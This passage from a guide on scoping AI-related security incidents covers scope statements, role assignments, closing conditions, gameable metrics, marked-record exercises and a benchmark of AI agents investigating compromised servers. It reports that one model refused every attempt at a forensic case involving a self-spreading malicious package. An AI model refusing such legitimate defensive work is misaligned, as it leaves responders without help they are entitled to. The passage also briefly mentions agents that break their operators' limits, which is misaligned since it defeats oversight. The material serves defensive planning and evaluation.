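The first report should therefore separate confirmed findings from possibilities. Suppose the three datasets in the 15-asset example contain customer records, and the company becomes aware of the breach on 12 May. By 15 May it can report that an intruder altered D1, that the earliest known change was on 4 May, and that the stolen token may also have let the intruder copy data from all three datasets. The company should also give the largest number of people who could be affected and say that the start date is provisional.

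If someone then finds the backup showing that D1 was already altered on 1 May, the company should send a correction with the old date, the new date and the evidence for the change. It should also tell the customers who use endpoint E1 that it is no longer cleared.

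## Making scoping repeatable and accountable

In the 15-asset example, the company can correct its report to the regulator only if it knows what it reported on 15 May, what evidence it relied on and who approved the list. Many organisations might struggle to produce this information. ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people in IT audit, security and related fields. Only 43% were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, and 27% had little or no confidence.

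### Who does what

CoSAI gives an example responsibility matrix and tells organisations to adapt it. The matrix covers five activities: declaring an incident, technical investigation, taking a model offline, external communications and the post-mortem report. For each, it shows who does the work (responsible), who has the final say (accountable), who gives advice (consulted) and who only receives updates (informed).

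Scoping has no separate row, so it presumably belongs to the technical investigation, where the AI engineer is both responsible and accountable. That is sensible for finding a fault in a pipeline, but in scoping the engineer who trained model M1 could also be the one who decides whether M1 is safe to keep in service. The row proposed below, shown with one role per line, separates the two jobs.

| Role | Part in scoping | Duties |
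|---|---|---|
| Incident lead | Consulted | Sets priorities, and decides which services to restrict or withdraw |
| Scope owner | Accountable | Maintains the scope statement and approves every status in it |
| Model and data engineers | Responsible | Trace lineage, compare digests and run tests |
| Asset owners | Consulted | Supply records and explain which activity is normal |
| Legal staff | Consulted | Identify reporting deadlines, and check that notices promise no more than the evidence supports |
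| Independent reviewer | Consulted | Rechecks cleared assets and tests the closing conditions |

The scope owner should not be the incident lead, who is under pressure to restore services, because each addition to the list delays restoration. The lead still decides whether to take a model offline, as in CoSAI's matrix. Asset owners have a similar reason to want their systems cleared, so they give evidence but do not approve a status. Legal staff can change the wording of a notice, but not the status of an asset.

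The reviewer can come from another team or another company. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends working with independent external auditors and evaluators. The guidance mainly concerns highly capable agents that break their operator's limits without being told to, but an outside check is just as useful after an attack.

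A small company without six people for these roles can give one person several of them, as long as nobody reviews their own work. Each role also needs a deputy for when its holder is unavailable. LiteLLM's malicious images, for example, stayed online while the staff who could remove them were asleep. The organisation should settle all this in its policy before an incident. Four of the nine policy topics Brennen lists are about people: who takes part, who decides, who is accountable and who revises the procedures.

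### The scope statement

Existing incident forms are a poor substitute for a scope statement. The *AI Incident Response Plan Form* from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics has one box each for the AI system's name, vendor and version, the data sources involved and the incident's duration. It has no place for each asset's status, the evidence for that status or who approved it, so a responder could not easily record that dataset D1 is affected and D2 is cleared.

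A scope statement needs a row for each asset. Above the rows, it should give the incident's name, the version number, the time of issue, the changes since the previous version and the time of the next update. The three rows below come from version 3 of the example company's statement. The names are invented, and the times are in UTC.

| Asset and version | Status | Evidence | Exposure window | Confidence | Decision | Approver and time |
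|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1, as found on 12 May | Affected by alteration; copying unknown | 40 records differ from the 30 April copy, and the bucket's log shows a write with the stolen token | From 4 May until the last copy is out of use | High | Keep this copy as evidence and train only on the 30 April version | A. Novak, 13 May, 09:40 |
| M1, as released | Cleared of alteration | M1 read D1 on 2 May, before the first logged change, and its file still has the digest recorded after training | None, if 4 May is correct | Medium | Keep endpoint E1 running | A. Novak, 13 May, 09:55 |
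| M4, as found on 12 May | Unknown | No training-run record | Start unknown | Not applicable | Restrict endpoint E5; J. Park searches the job logs until 16 May, after which M4 counts as exposed | A. Novak (status) and T. Weiss, incident lead (restriction), 13 May, 10:10 |

Confidence describes how well the evidence supports the status, not how serious the harm is. A simple rule is to rate it high when two independent records agree, medium when the status depends on one record that the intruder could not have changed, and low when it depends on weaker evidence. D1 is rated high because the file comparison and the log agree. M1 is rated medium because the log is the only evidence that the alteration happened on 4 May.

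The evidence column should identify a record that someone else can open, such as a named log and its digest. A reviewer cannot verify an entry such as "Checked by the data team."

The company should never overwrite an old version. Suppose the 1 May backup turns up, and version 4 changes M1 from cleared to exposed. Version 3 shows that the company considered E1 safe from 13 May, so staff can work out which customers relied on that assurance and need a correction. Version 3 also lets a reviewer judge Novak's decision by the evidence available at the time. Without it, Novak might seem to have ignored the backup.

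Old versions should go into storage that the response team cannot edit. Access should be limited to those who need it, because a list of unrepaired systems would be useful to another attacker. Each stolen credential should appear only as a digest or reference number, as in agent logs.

### When to close the investigation

The team should agree on closing conditions before an incident, and a reviewer should be able to test each one without relying on the team's word.

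| Condition | How the reviewer tests it |
|---|---|
| A complete round of the search added no new asset | Read the record of the links followed and places searched, then repeat one of the searches |
| A named person is investigating each unknown asset or has accepted its risk | Ask that person to confirm it, and check that the entry has an end date |
| A test confirmed that every revoked credential no longer works | Compare the list of exposed credentials with the test results, and try a few again |
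| Someone else rechecked a sample of the cleared assets | Choose the sample, and work from the original records instead of the first investigator's notes |

The person who accepts the risk of an unknown asset should be a manager with authority over the service that uses it. Naming a junior engineer would meet the condition as worded, but an engineer usually cannot withdraw the service or cover the resulting costs.

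The sample has to be larger than many people would expect. Suppose a team has cleared 60 assets, 3 of them wrongly. If the reviewer picks 10 at random, the chance of including at least one of the three is 1 − (50 × 49 × 48)/(60 × 59 × 58), or about 43%. The chance rises to about 71% with 20 assets and reaches 95% with 38. For a list this short, rechecking everything may be simpler.

For a longer list, the reviewer can do better than picking assets at random by choosing which evidence to check. In the 15-asset example, four of the six cleared assets (M1, E1, M3 and E4) depend on the storage bucket's log, so checking that the log is complete tests all four at once. A reviewer who picked at random might recheck D2's digest and miss any gap in the log. If the reviewer finds an error, the team should recheck every asset it cleared with the same evidence and run another round of the search.

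An organisation can reopen an investigation after closing it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents, and the organisation should keep one open after the investigation closes, because a customer or researcher may be the first to notice an asset that the team missed.

### Measures and how people can game them

Three measures give a reasonable picture of how well scoping went.

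| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first scope | Time of the first scope statement − time of the first credible alert | 09:50 − 09:00 = 50 minutes |
| Share left unknown | Unknown assets at closure ÷ all assets on the list at closure | 3 ÷ 15 = 20% |
| Late additions | Assets added after closure ÷ all assets on the final list | 6 ÷ 40 = 15% |

A team could shorten its time to first scope by issuing a nearly empty list, so the first scope should count only if it includes everything that the known credentials and links could reach. The team could also delay declaring an incident, so the time should be measured from the first credible alert.

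The easiest way to reduce the share of assets left unknown is to relabel them as cleared. A team could also pad the list. If 3 of 15 assets are unknown, adding 45 laptops that obviously had nothing to do with the attack cuts the share from 20% to 5%, although nobody has learned anything about M4. The report should give the number of unknown assets as well as the percentage, and the reviewer should check some of the assets whose status changed from unknown.

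Padding also reduces the share of late additions, as does treating a late discovery as a separate incident. A team that stops looking after closure will record no late additions. To make the share meaningful, the organisation can search again at a fixed time after closure, such as 90 days, and count everything that traces back to the same attack. CoSAI suggests holding the post-incident review within one to two weeks of resolution, which is too early to calculate this measure.

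Counting late additions misses a serious error, which is wrongly clearing an asset. M1 and E1 were already on the list when their status changed from cleared to exposed, so neither counts as an addition. The organisation should separately report the share of cleared assets that later lost that status, which here is 2 of 6, or 33%.

These figures are more useful for finding weak records than for rewarding staff. An organisation may have only one or two serious incidents a year, so a fall from 15% to 5% could easily be chance. In a real incident, nobody knows the complete list of affected assets, so the true error rate is unknown. An exercise avoids this problem because its organiser can know the complete list.

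### Exercises that test scoping

A good test of lineage records is to plant a marked entry in a dataset and time how long the team takes to find every model trained on that data.

1. An organiser from outside the response team adds a harmless, unique record, such as a fictional customer with a random identifier, to a test copy of a dataset.
2. Engineers train, fine-tune and compress several small models in the usual way, some using the marked data and some not.
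3. The organiser keeps a private list of every copy of the record and every model that trained on it.
4. The response team receives the digest of the changed dataset, and the clock starts.
5. The organiser compares the team's list with the private one.

Suppose 12 models trained on the record and, after four hours, the team lists 10, of which 9 are right. The team has found 75% of the affected models (9 ÷ 12), and 90% of its list is correct (9 ÷ 10). The three missed models matter more than the one wrong entry, and the organiser should find out which missing record caused each omission.

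The organiser should compile the private list by noting each copy and training run as it happens. The list must not come from the company's own lineage records, or the exercise would repeat any errors in them. Test models are safer to use than live ones, since the marker is hard to remove from a model that has been trained on it.

Small changes to the exercise can test other parts of the procedure. The organiser could delete one model's run record to see whether the team marks that model's status as unknown or wrongly clears it. Copying the dataset under another name would test whether the team searches by digest. The organiser could also supply an earlier start date halfway through and check whether the team reopens the assets it has cleared.

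Published guidance recommends exercises, but rarely ones that test finding every affected asset. CoSAI suggests quarterly tabletop exercises (discussions of attack scenarios), along with drills in log analysis, containment and recovery, and simulated attacks that include data poisoning. It doesn't list finding every affected asset as a skill to test. Brennen describes a 60-minute role-play in which a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos. Participants practice making decisions but don't have to trace anything.

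Reported findings from AI incident exercises are mostly about coordination. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises that brought together companies, US agencies and international participants to find ways to share information and work together. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that the first exercise helped CISA and companies learn whom to contact in each other's organisations, and helped identify possible new threats. These contacts are useful when a supplier holds the logs, but the findings do not show how accurately the participants could have scoped an attack.

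*Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reports an ISACA survey of more than 1,800 security professionals. It found that 64% had never run an AI incident exercise, 17% included AI incidents in broader exercises, and 8% ran AI incident exercises regularly. When asked about playbooks, 48% either said their organisation had none for AI incidents or did not know whether it had one.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* that 71% of organisations have not run such exercises. This may be the European figure, since Hinton says European organisations run fewer of them.

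### AI agents as scoping assistants

AI agents can read logs and files much faster than people, and security teams already use them widely. According to Hinton, 41% of teams using AI automate threat detection and response with it, up from 32% in 2025. But *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*, in the Journal of Accountancy, cites a separate survey by the training company SANS Institute in which 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings in AI for detection and response. Two-thirds said AI guidance had misled them at least once in the past year.

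*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how well agents investigate a break-in. For this benchmark, the researchers set up and attacked ten cloud servers, then copied each server's disk. An agent receives the copy with a security product's alerts and scan results. It has to reconstruct the attack, report the server's weaknesses and write a repair plan. Only 30–40% of the attacker's actions trigger alerts, so the agent has to find the rest by searching the disk.

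Security experts divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints. For detection, an agent can earn up to three points at a checkpoint for finding the problem, citing evidence and identifying the cause. For planning, it can earn one point for a correct repair and another for a complete one. Three AI models graded the reports, and Wang and colleagues averaged the models' scores. All three were among the 23 models tested, but their grades showed little bias towards models from their own families. When a human expert graded a sample, the scores were within one point of the AI grades at 98% of checkpoints.

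Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest overall, with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning. It refused every attempt at one case, which involved a self-spreading malicious package, so its averages cover only nine servers. No model found and fixed everything on any server. A team that plans to rely on an agent needs a second model ready in case the first refuses.

An attacker can leave footholds, which are changes that let them return after a restart or clean-up. Finding the entry point did not mean finding every foothold. On one server, the attacker guessed a password and left three: a scheduled task, a startup service and a line in a file that runs when someone logs in.

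| What the agent had to find on this server | Models that found it |
|---|---|
| The entry point | 23 of 23 |
| The scheduled task | 23 of 23 |
| The startup service | 23 of 23 |
| The line in the login file | 8 of 23 |

Another checkpoint tested whether the agent had searched the whole server for footholds. No model scored above 0.67 out of 3, and 17 scored zero. The best score for the same kind of search on another server was higher, at 2.

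The pattern was reversed on a Windows server, where almost every model found the disguised service and scheduled task that the attacker had left, but nearly all missed how the attacker got in. Most of the alerts for that server were about the later stages of the attack. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents tend to follow the alerts they receive and rarely search the rest of the system. An agent used for scoping could trace one poisoned dataset well and never look for a second one.

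Asking another model to check the work helps less than a team might expect. Of the 23 models, 15 missed the line in the login file, so two models picked at random would have had about a 42% chance of both missing it (15 × 14)/(23 × 22).

Written procedures helped more. When Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 general instructions based on how experts investigate, its score for detecting footholds rose from 68% to 88%. The same instructions lowered GLM-5.1's detection score by 12 points on one server, probably because the model stopped after the last listed category. Teams should therefore give an agent their search procedure, but also tell it to look for things the procedure doesn't mention.

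Even without these instructions, the agents did much better than a conventional scanner, which scored 2.1% for detecting footholds. The agents are therefore worth using, as long as people do not treat their lists as complete.

SecRespond did not test Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026. These models may do considerably better, although newer versions in the benchmark did not always beat older ones. The benchmark also covers only single servers, with no training runs or descendant models to trace. An organisation can address both limitations by giving a current agent the marked-record exercise and comparing the agent's results with those of its own staff.

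An agent should be allowed to add assets to the list but not to clear them until it has done well in such tests, because wrongly clearing an asset does far more harm than wrongly adding one. The agent should cite the record behind each addition so that an engineer can confirm the link. It should work on copies of the evidence, with the same isolation as any other AI forensic tool.
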